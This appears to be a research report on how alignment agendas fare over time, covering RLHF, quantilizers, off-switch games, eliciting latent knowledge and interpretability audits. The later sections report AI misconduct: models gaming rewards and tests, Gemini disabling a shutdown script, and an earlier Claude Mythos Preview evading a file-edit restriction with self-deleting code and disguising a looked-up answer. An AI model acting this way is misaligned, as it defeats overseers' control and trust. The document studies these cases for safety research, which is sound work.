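- CompCert (2005), a verified compiler for the C language, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof.
- seL4 (2009), a verified operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else), took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

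Nobody had to read the whole proof to trust it, because a computer program checked each step. The critics had considered automatic verification, but they doubted that a long proof nobody reads should give anyone confidence in a program. Trust now depends on the checking program and the specification, both much shorter than the proof. But one kernel took 20 person-years, so the critics were right about the effort required.

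Verification has since reached products that many people use. Lean (2026), a presentation about the proof language Lean, describes verified code in an Amazon service that protects privacy by adding random noise to data. For one common type of noise, this code runs more than twice as fast as a standard unverified library. Microsoft is verifying the code its engineers write for its main cryptographic library, and adapting the proofs as that code changes. These examples come from people promoting the language, but they address the old objection that proofs cannot keep up with changing software.

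AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4. Zhang (2026) describes a different system that proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects. In both cases, human engineers had already done a large part of the job by dividing the work into separate theorems.

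Two other results come closer to replacing the human effort. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou had a coding assistant prove that one stage of a compiler was correct, without any human-written proof code. The assistant used as a template a closely related proof that had taken experts several months. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs reports translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, and verifying the translations, with about 2 person-days of human work. The company estimates that people alone would have needed 2.75 person-years. Translating a textbook is easier than verifying new software, so the 350-fold saving won't carry over directly.

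In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as still too expensive for most production use. People also still have to write the specification. According to notes on a *PAgE 2026 Keynote* (2026), AI agents have shown they can prove code correct against specifications that people wrote. The 1979 critics are still right that a flawless proof will not reveal a requirement missing from the specification.

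By the definition of "confirmed" used here, verification was confirmed for small, critical systems in 2009, 42 years after Floyd's paper. It is still live for ordinary software.

### Fates, durations and early signs

| Program | Fate | Years from launch | Signs in the first ten years | How contemporaries judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's program (1921) | Refuted in its original form in 1930; proof theory survives | 9 | Many partial results; some proofs needed repair | Too hopeful until 1930, then right within months |
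| Cybernetics (1948) | Absorbed by the late 1960s | About 20 | Very wide spread; no agreed test | Enthusiasts overrated it as a single science |
| Neural networks (1958) | Dormant from about 1969, revived in 1986, confirmed from 2012 | 54 | Failed promises, known limits, departing groups | Right about single-layer networks, wrong about the approach |
| Fifth Generation project (1982) | Dissolved in 1992; expert-system rules absorbed into business software | 10 | Large budget; no breakthrough in language | Rivals overrated it; early skeptics were right |
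| Program verification (1967) | Confirmed for small critical systems in 2009; live elsewhere | 42 | High cost; few real programs verified | Critics were right about cost, wrong that it had to fail |

These five cases are hand-picked, so they illustrate possible outcomes but can't be used to estimate how often each occurs. Historians study neural networks and verification partly because both recovered, so two successes in five do not imply a base rate of 40%.

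Of the five programs, neural networks misled people most. By 1969 almost all five signals were bad. The bold predictions of 1958 had not come true, and performance fell off rapidly on harder tasks. Widrow had turned to a narrower use of the method, two of the three main American groups had left, and funders were leaving too. Only spread had ever looked good, since Minsky and Papert thought that as many as a hundred groups had tried perceptrons. A forecaster would have been right to predict no major success by 1980 but badly wrong to predict that there would never be any. Neural networks took decades to recover, and they are a documented example of Feyerabend's objection that declining programs can recover.

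Rosenblatt had identified what was missing, a way to train deeper networks, as early as 1962. Such knowledge is weak evidence that a program will recover, because researchers in most failing programs can name something that would save them. The scope of the negative results was a better guide. Gödel's theorem applied to every finitary method that Hilbert's group had used, whereas Minsky and Papert's theorems applied only to the simplest kind of network. When someone publishes an impossibility proof against an alignment agenda, a forecaster should check whether it rules out the agenda's whole method or only the version that researchers can build so far.

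The durations also matter for judging young agendas. The two clear failures took 9 and 10 years, while the two successes took 42 and 54. If that pattern is at all typical, some programs will fail within their first decade, but very few will succeed that early.

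## What became of earlier alignment agendas

Older alignment agendas are a closer comparison for today's than cell theory or the perceptron. In August 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a guide to who was working on what. A forecaster can treat its agendas as a cohort and check which are still active.

### The 2022 cohort

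Earlier alignment agendas can be traced through three annual reviews. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Gavin and a co-author listed the agendas they had heard of that at least one person was working on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from that list and added a "graveyard" of inactive work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the twelve months to November 30, 2025.

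The reviews are useful but rough. The reviewers spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. Gavin guessed that the 2023 review contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and an early version of the 2025 review gave three papers titles that did not exist, until someone from the group in question complained. The number of links rose from about 200 to 300 to 800 across the three reviews, partly because the reviewers looked harder. Arb Research warns that a missing paper or researcher is not strong evidence of anything.

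Larsen and Lifland organized their guide mostly by people and organizations. This report lists agendas instead, so it drops entries with no single central claim, such as a professor's whole research group, and merges duplicates, such as several interpretability teams. That leaves twenty agendas. The labels below are judgments and mean the same as they do for older research programs, with two clarifications. An agenda still counts as live if people pursue its original claim under another name. If the group behind an agenda stopped working on it, the agenda counts as dissolved only if no other group clearly took over.

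| Agenda in 2022 | Label | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Confirmed | Standard method for training chatbots |
| Tests for dangerous abilities (Alignment Research Center) | Confirmed | Developers and governments test models before release |
| Overseeing AI through its written reasoning (Tamera Lanham) | Absorbed | Developers monitor written reasoning |
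| Splitting questions into small parts (Ought) | Absorbed | Feedback on individual reasoning steps |
| Shard theory: values as a collection of learned influences (Team Shard) | Absorbed | Methods for editing a model's internal activity |
| Standards for truthful AI (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Absorbed | Lie detectors and honesty tests |
| Adversarial training: learning from attacks (Redwood Research) | Dissolved | Redwood turned to containing untrusted AI |
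| Video games as a testbed (Encultured) | Dissolved | Gone from the annual reviews by 2024 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Alignment Research Center) | Live | Split into theory and experiments |
| Assistance games (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | Live | Small, with new papers in 2025 |
| Using AI to do alignment research (OpenAI) | Live | Continues mostly at other organizations |
| Deception by trained models (Evan Hubinger) | Live | Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic |
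| Extending human concepts to new situations (Aligned AI) | Live | New paper in 2025 |
| Copying human social instincts (Steven Byrnes) | Live | One to five people |
| Cooperation between AI systems (Center on Long-Term Risk) | Live | Several groups study it |
| Infra-Bayesianism: a theory of learning under deep uncertainty (Vanessa Kosoy) | Live | About three people |
| Selection theorems: what kinds of agent training favors (John Wentworth) | Live | Now mainly a theory of shared concepts |
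| Mechanistic interpretability | Live | |
| Debate | Live | |
| Agent foundations | Live | |

Of the 20 agendas, 12 are live, 4 absorbed, 2 confirmed, 2 dissolved and none refuted. The confirmation rate is 10%, but with a sample this small the underlying rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

Both "confirmed" labels can be disputed. OpenAI had already used human feedback to train a language model for its customers by January 2022, so that success predates the cohort. Tests for dangerous abilities work as their inventors intended, but the 2024 review calls such testing "arguably not itself safety work". Under a strict count, then, no new alignment method would qualify as confirmed since 2022.

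A generous count could add Lanham's proposal, which Gavin describes as training models to write out their actual reasoning and penalizing reasoning that looked dangerous. Developers have adopted the practice of monitoring models' reasoning. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that penalizing bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it, so the penalties are now something to avoid. Depending on these choices, the number confirmed is between zero and three.

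Counting teams or names can make a surviving agenda look dead. The 2024 graveyard lists the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the name of OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, though researchers elsewhere continued both lines of work. If we count ideas instead, we can overstate survival, because almost any successor can pass as the same idea. The label for selection theorems is doubtful for this reason.

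The follow-up period is also short, and the last review is a year old. Excluding human feedback, 7 of 19 agendas stopped being live in a little over three years. At that pace, one or two of the remaining 12 would have ended by December 2026 without the table showing it, and about half of a cohort would be gone after five years. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years, which suggests either faster turnover before 2022 or a stricter definition of the same agenda.

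The 20 cases are also not independent. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), helped invent training on human feedback, iterated amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge. The cohort also includes only agendas still active in 2022. Quantilizers and impact measures, two well-known proposals of the 2010s, had no entries of their own in Larsen and Lifland's guide.

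### Training on human feedback

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback in its modern form in 2017. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down, such as a good backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

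chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If behavior A scores 2 points higher than behavior B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The system was then trained to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Training with human feedback moved to language models within a few years. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This tested the method on the real task against the obvious alternative, a bigger model, about five years after the method was proposed. Program verification took 42 years to reach a comparable point. Human feedback immediately improved products, so companies had reasons to adopt it that were unrelated to safety.

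By 2023 Gavin estimated that roughly 1,000 people worked on this and similar ways of adjusting a model's output, and called it "not really an agenda". The 2024 review describes it as an industrialized form of reward learning, the older study of how machines can learn what people want.

The weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback is that it rewards whatever people approve of. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of training could make language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The method has been shown to work on tasks that people can judge. Its inventors were already working on other proposals for harder tasks by 2018.

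### Quantilizers and the penalty for drifting

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to get useful work from an optimizer whose goal is slightly wrong. An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest score, which may be high only because the scoring has a flaw. A quantilizer begins with a base distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was, which gives a guarantee for any kind of harm:

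expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Developers who train on human feedback often do something similar. They subtract a penalty when the new model drifts from the original one:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the new model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, it favors high-scoring outputs that the original model could plausibly have produced.

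The likeness does not hold for rare disasters, because a quantilizer limits how much it can multiply any probability, while the penalty limits an average. Suppose the original model would cause a disaster once in a million tries. A 1% quantilizer could multiply that probability by at most 100, to once in 10,000 tries. The KL divergence of that quantilizer is ln 100, or about 4.6. But another model with the same divergence could cause the disaster about 38% of the time, if it otherwise behaved like the original.

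Training would produce such a model only if the reward model mistakenly gave the disaster a very high score, which is the case quantilizers were meant to handle. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, describes the problem more generally. If extreme errors in the reward are common enough, a model can earn very high reward with only a small KL divergence from the original model, yet be no more useful than the original.

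Repeated training weakens both safeguards. If developers start each round from the previous round's model, three rounds with a 100-fold limit per round allow a millionfold increase. Developers adopted the penalty mainly to keep text readable and to stop models from exploiting the reward model, so they can relax it whenever another method does this better.

The penalty came from separate work on reinforcement learning, so it isn't a clear case of industry adopting Taylor's idea. Quantilizers fit best under "absorbed", because researchers still pursue their aim in a small area called mild optimization. Arb Research lists four outputs in that area for 2025, including a Google DeepMind method that trains a system to plan only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval for anything longer.

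### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this setup, a person and a robot play a game in which they share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behavior. The robot's uncertainty about the reward can also give it a reason to let the person switch it off.

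Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person blocks the action whenever it would be harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to the person.

This result depends on the person's judgment. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot should stop deferring once e exceeds 40%. The robot also has no reason to defer once it is certain what the person wants, even if it is mistaken about that. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a more recent paper, shows that a robot with private information may sometimes avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational.

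No single result stopped the agenda. The games are very hard to solve on a computer, and training on human feedback gave developers a much easier way to learn from people. A small group still works on the agenda, and in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reported a method that can handle a building game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is technical progress, but the task is still far from the ones developers care about.

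### Impact measures

Impact measures penalize an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. In the version that Alex Turner and colleagues developed, the penalty depends on how an action changes the system's ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing:

score = task reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve other goals

A cleaning robot might earn a reward of 10 by taking a short route and breaking a vase, or 8 by going around. Breaking the vase changes its ability to achieve three other goals by 6, 3 and 0 points, an average of 3. The penalty is λ times this average. The short route scores 7 when λ = 1, so the robot goes around, but 8.5 when λ = 0.5, so it breaks the vase.

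The method reduced side effects in simple simulated worlds, but what it should do in the real world is harder to say. Curing a disease has an enormous impact, and most people would want a system to do it. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when a disaster is already on its way.

Nobody proved that these problems were fatal. Turner moved to shard theory and then to methods for editing a model's internal activity, and the 2024 review has no entry for impact measures. The best label is "dissolved", though the proposal may turn out to be dormant. Side effects now have a practical importance they lacked in 2019, because AI agents can delete files and send emails.

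### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification was an attempt to train an AI system on questions too hard for a person to judge. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described the procedure in 2018:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of a weak AI assistant answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. The assistant trains to give the combined answer directly.
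4. The person repeats the process with the improved assistant, which can now handle harder questions.

The central claim was that people can break almost any important question into parts small enough to judge separately. One difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each question is split into three, five rounds of splitting produce 243 small questions. Even if each answer has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.99²⁴³, or about 9%. The method therefore also needs ways to catch mistakes.

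The method worked on all five simple algorithmic tasks in the 2018 experiments. Ought, a research nonprofit, tried the harder part by having people answer questions in small pieces. It later concentrated on Elicit, an AI research assistant that began as an Ought project. According to the 2024 review, Elicit promoted feedback on a system's reasoning steps rather than only on its final answers.

The 2024 review also asks whether OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems in many written steps, was the "revenge of factored cognition" (factored cognition is another name for splitting up questions). The resemblance is only partial, because developers train such models largely by rewarding correct final answers, whereas amplification was meant for questions whose final answers nobody could check. The technique has spread without its original safety purpose, so "absorbed" is the right label.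 *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) still gives the original proposal as an example of how to supervise AI when people can't evaluate the output directly.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond. ARC wanted to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions according to the system's latent knowledge.

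People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Training on these answers therefore can't be used to select the honest reporter, even though the two give different answers in the cases that matter most, where the person would be wrong.

ARC tested proposals by looking for any conceivable AI system on which they would fail. Its contest in early 2022 drew 197 entries, and 32 won prizes for useful ideas, but no entry solved the problem. The work has since split in two.

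ARC turned to "heuristic explanations", which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. According to Arb Research, ARC now aims to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs would. This is a much smaller goal than making any AI system report what it knows. ARC sees it as a step toward larger goals, so the change could be sensible focus or a sign of trouble. One reason for concern is a 2025 critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, by Dávid Matolcsi, whom the 2024 review lists among the people working on heuristic explanations.

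Other researchers stopped requiring a method that works in every conceivable case and began to experiment on real models. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 40 people do this, compared with 1 to 10 on heuristic explanations. In one 2025 study, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it, then tried to extract it. They could check their results because they had planted the secret. The original problem concerns facts that no person knows, so success on planted secrets is encouraging but does not show that the same methods would solve it.

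### Do agendas survive because they are easy?

John Wentworth thinks that an agenda's survival is a poor sign of its value. His December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, new researchers look at the hardest parts of alignment, make no progress, and find reasons to work on something easier. The easier work produces results, which attract grants and more newcomers, so the field can drift toward problems that don't matter even if everyone is honest.

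Wentworth's preferred remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who might make progress on the hard parts. This may not work, because the recruits would face the same incentives as everyone else.

A more basic reply is that researchers disagree about which problems are hard. Arb Research sorts many agendas by how difficult they assume alignment to be, from an "optimistic" case, in which a model's written reasoning is reliable, to a "worst" case, in which models seek power and hide it. If the optimistic case is right, much of the work Wentworth places under the streetlight addresses the actual problem. Another reply draws on Laudan, who thought a high rate of solved problems was a good reason to pursue a program, even before accepting it.

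The cohort partly supports Wentworth's view. Tractable work has grown far larger, and Arb Research counted more than 500 people working on adjusting models' outputs in 2025. But the difficult theoretical agendas continued. Infra-Bayesianism had about three people in both 2024 and 2025, and Wentworth's own work on shared concepts had between one and ten. Tractability seems to have affected how large agendas grew more than whether they lasted.

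Redwood's adversarial training project was very tractable, which made its failure easier to see. A theoretical agenda that can't fail a test may survive for as long as a few people find it interesting. The label "live" is therefore only weak evidence in favor of an agenda, especially one that never faces a test.

### What founders and funders do

Redwood, a safety nonprofit, hoped to train a system that would almost never fail, even under attack. As a trial, it built a filter to stop a language model from writing stories in which someone gets hurt. On ordinary prompts, the filter cut the rate of such stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Training on attacks was less impressive, roughly doubling the time people needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with special tools and from 20 to 44 minutes without them.

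Doubling an attacker's work is useful but falls far short of producing a system that almost never fails. Redwood published the results in 2022 and later admitted that its first account had been too positive. By November 2023, Gavin was calling Redwood's attempts to train for harmlessness "defunct" and listing the group under AI control, which tries to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The founders had a strong incentive to defend the original project, so their decision to stop was strong evidence against it.

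Other departures were less informative about an agenda's prospects. Christiano shifted his focus away from human feedback while it was succeeding, because it left a harder problem unsolved. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. MIRI closed its agent foundations team, but some of the researchers continued the work elsewhere. A forecaster should ask whether the founders have abandoned the idea or only changed jobs, and whether their stated reason is technical.

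Grants can hide such changes because funders often support an organization rather than an agenda. Gavin put Redwood's resources at $5.3 million for the year before the 2023 review, and the 2024 review found $6.4 million in announced funding for 2023 and 2024. These figures don't show that Redwood had dropped one agenda and started another. Kang and colleagues found that funding also lagged behind changes in biomedicine, where new grants kept appearing after most collapses.

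We can't estimate a likelihood ratio for a founder abandoning an agenda, because only two agendas in the cohort dissolved and the "dissolved" label depends partly on whether the founders stopped. In our judgment, forecasters should lower an agenda's chances considerably if a founder abandons it and publishes technical reasons, but only a little if a team closes and its members continue the work elsewhere. Continued funding for the same organization should hardly change the forecast.

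## Interpretability research and the signs of its likely fate

Mechanistic interpretability is one of the 2022 cohort's active agendas, but its researchers no longer all share one aim. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network well enough to explain its behavior in general from its internal computations. The modest aim is to build tools that read or change a network's internal state well enough to help with a particular safety task, such as catching a model that hides its reasons. One aim could succeed while the other fails, so each needs its own forecast.

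### Sparse autoencoders

At every layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, its activations. Each number, or neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition.

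In a made-up example, two neurons have to represent three concepts. The model gives each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

When the text is about a car, the neurons read −0.5 and 0.87, and neither number alone means "car".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions without any labels.

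1. Researchers record a large number of activations while the model reads text.
2. An encoder converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each latent by that latent's own direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

loss = (size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × sum of the latents

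5. Researchers, or another AI model, read the texts on which a latent is highest and guess what concept it represents.

The loss needs its last term because many sets of latents can rebuild the same activation. The three directions above add up to zero, so "one car" produces the same activation as "one cat, two cars and one boat". The last term penalizes the sum of the latents, which is 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so training favors the first. But the term also makes the SAE understate how strongly a concept is present. If f is the car latent and λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9 instead of the correct value of 1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposed a design that reduces such biases.

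Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show how features lead to one another. Amodei's example is a model answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input by way of sparse features. It serves as a readable stand-in for part of the model.
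2. They run the stand-in on one prompt and calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature, by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of the connection.
3. They discard the weak connections. What remains is a graph in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".
4. They test the graph on the original model. If they replace the "Texas" feature with "California", the answer should change to Sacramento.

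The last step matters because the graph describes the stand-in, which only approximates the model. Each graph also covers only one prompt. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. The following year, the team reported on whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with a simpler method, the linear probe, at detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labeled examples.

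The team expected SAEs to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up chance patterns in its training data, such as punctuation that is more common in the harmful requests. A detector built from a few readable concepts seemed less likely to do this.

The experiment used a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Both kinds of detector were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the jailbreaks in the test data differed from those in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that contained a dangerous request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

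Smith and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A detector that used only the best SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

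The SAEs seemed to discard relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

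Results on one task would not be enough to give up on a method, but other results pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that simple methods did about as well or better, even at spotting flawed data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes early gains that disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues cite an exception, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

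The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. It reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should be easier to find, though it didn't consider them useless.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering. It now starts with a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", a measurable exercise on today's models that stands in for the problem. It then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

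One reason was that the team had struggled to tell whether its earlier work was making progress. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. The team thinks it learned far more once it tried SAEs on tasks with a clear right answer.

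Another reason was that partial understanding had proved useful. In 2025 Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, a technique called steering, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The direction may also have carried concepts related to misbehavior, in which case 8% is too high. Directions from SAEs worked no better than simple steering, despite the research that had gone into them.

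The team could sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing its task took priority over allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

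Critics worry that proxy tasks will displace work on understanding models. Studying a network's internals takes time and resources that black-box methods don't need. If a score on a safety task decides which projects continue, only those that raise the score will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Some also argue that the most important scientific discoveries had no obvious use when people began working on them.

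The team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one exercise, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to find it. The team also agrees that some people should keep doing research out of curiosity. The critics are probably right about the incentives, but without an external test, researchers could go on for decades without learning whether their theories are right, as Meehl's psychologists could.

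### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple methods to finding a bug by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding should carry over better to future systems, because developers who know why a safety method works have some chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

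Gao's main evidence is a comparison of circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the circuit left out the model's other main components. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

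Researchers trained new models in which most connection weights are zero, so that each part affects few others. To test a circuit, they replaced the value of each part outside it with that part's average over the training text. If the model still performed the task, the circuit was sufficient for the task. This test is stricter than the 2022 one, which used averages from examples of the task itself.

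Gao acknowledges the comparison's obvious weakness, which is that the 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while the new ones come from models built to be readable. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to interpret than the circuits. Gao accepts that the method can't scale to the most capable models, and hopes instead for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

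Gao also argues that the ambitious aim has good measures of progress. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually tighten them. This lets them notice progress, but the need for weaker tests also shows how far away the goal is.

A reply posted under Gao's essay questions whether the goal is attainable. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Networks also sometimes compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the part look less important than it is. If ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely better than those from simple tools, their aim becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

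Another reply gives what may be the best reason for some people to keep pursuing the ambitious aim. If developers use a simple signal to decide which models to keep, they gradually select models that misbehave without triggering it. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and could help developers fix the cause.

### Interpretability in the audits of 2026

Most of what is known about interpretability's practical use comes from Anthropic, which includes it in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. By 2026 Anthropic was using a new tool alongside SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards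 descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The tool starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 with training.

It helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Searching the data for mismatched languages might also have found the problem, but the researchers first needed a reason to run that search.

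The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and they trust a claim more when it recurs at neighboring words. To test the tool, they took its description of a model's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit" and edited it to describe a mouse instead. Steering the model with the difference between the two versions changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

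The best comparison with other methods is an auditing exercise on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, and could find it even without access to the training data that had caused the problem. This is a real advantage over the baseline, though the tool's inventors ran the test and the problem was planted.

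Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model got around a restriction on editing files by injecting code that deleted itself afterward, and a comment in the code gave an innocent reason. Anthropic found that features related to strategic manipulation were active during the deletion, and the prose description called it a "cleanup to avoid detection".

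In the other case, the model had been told not to look up the answer to its task but came across it during a search. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Interpretability was hardly necessary to catch this, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". But the activations did help to show that the model probably hadn't looked for the answer deliberately, since no suspicious features were active when it ran the search.

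Interpretability contributed more to detecting whether the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns with clear signs, the model had not mentioned its suspicion, so people who read only the transcripts would have missed it. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed such signs.

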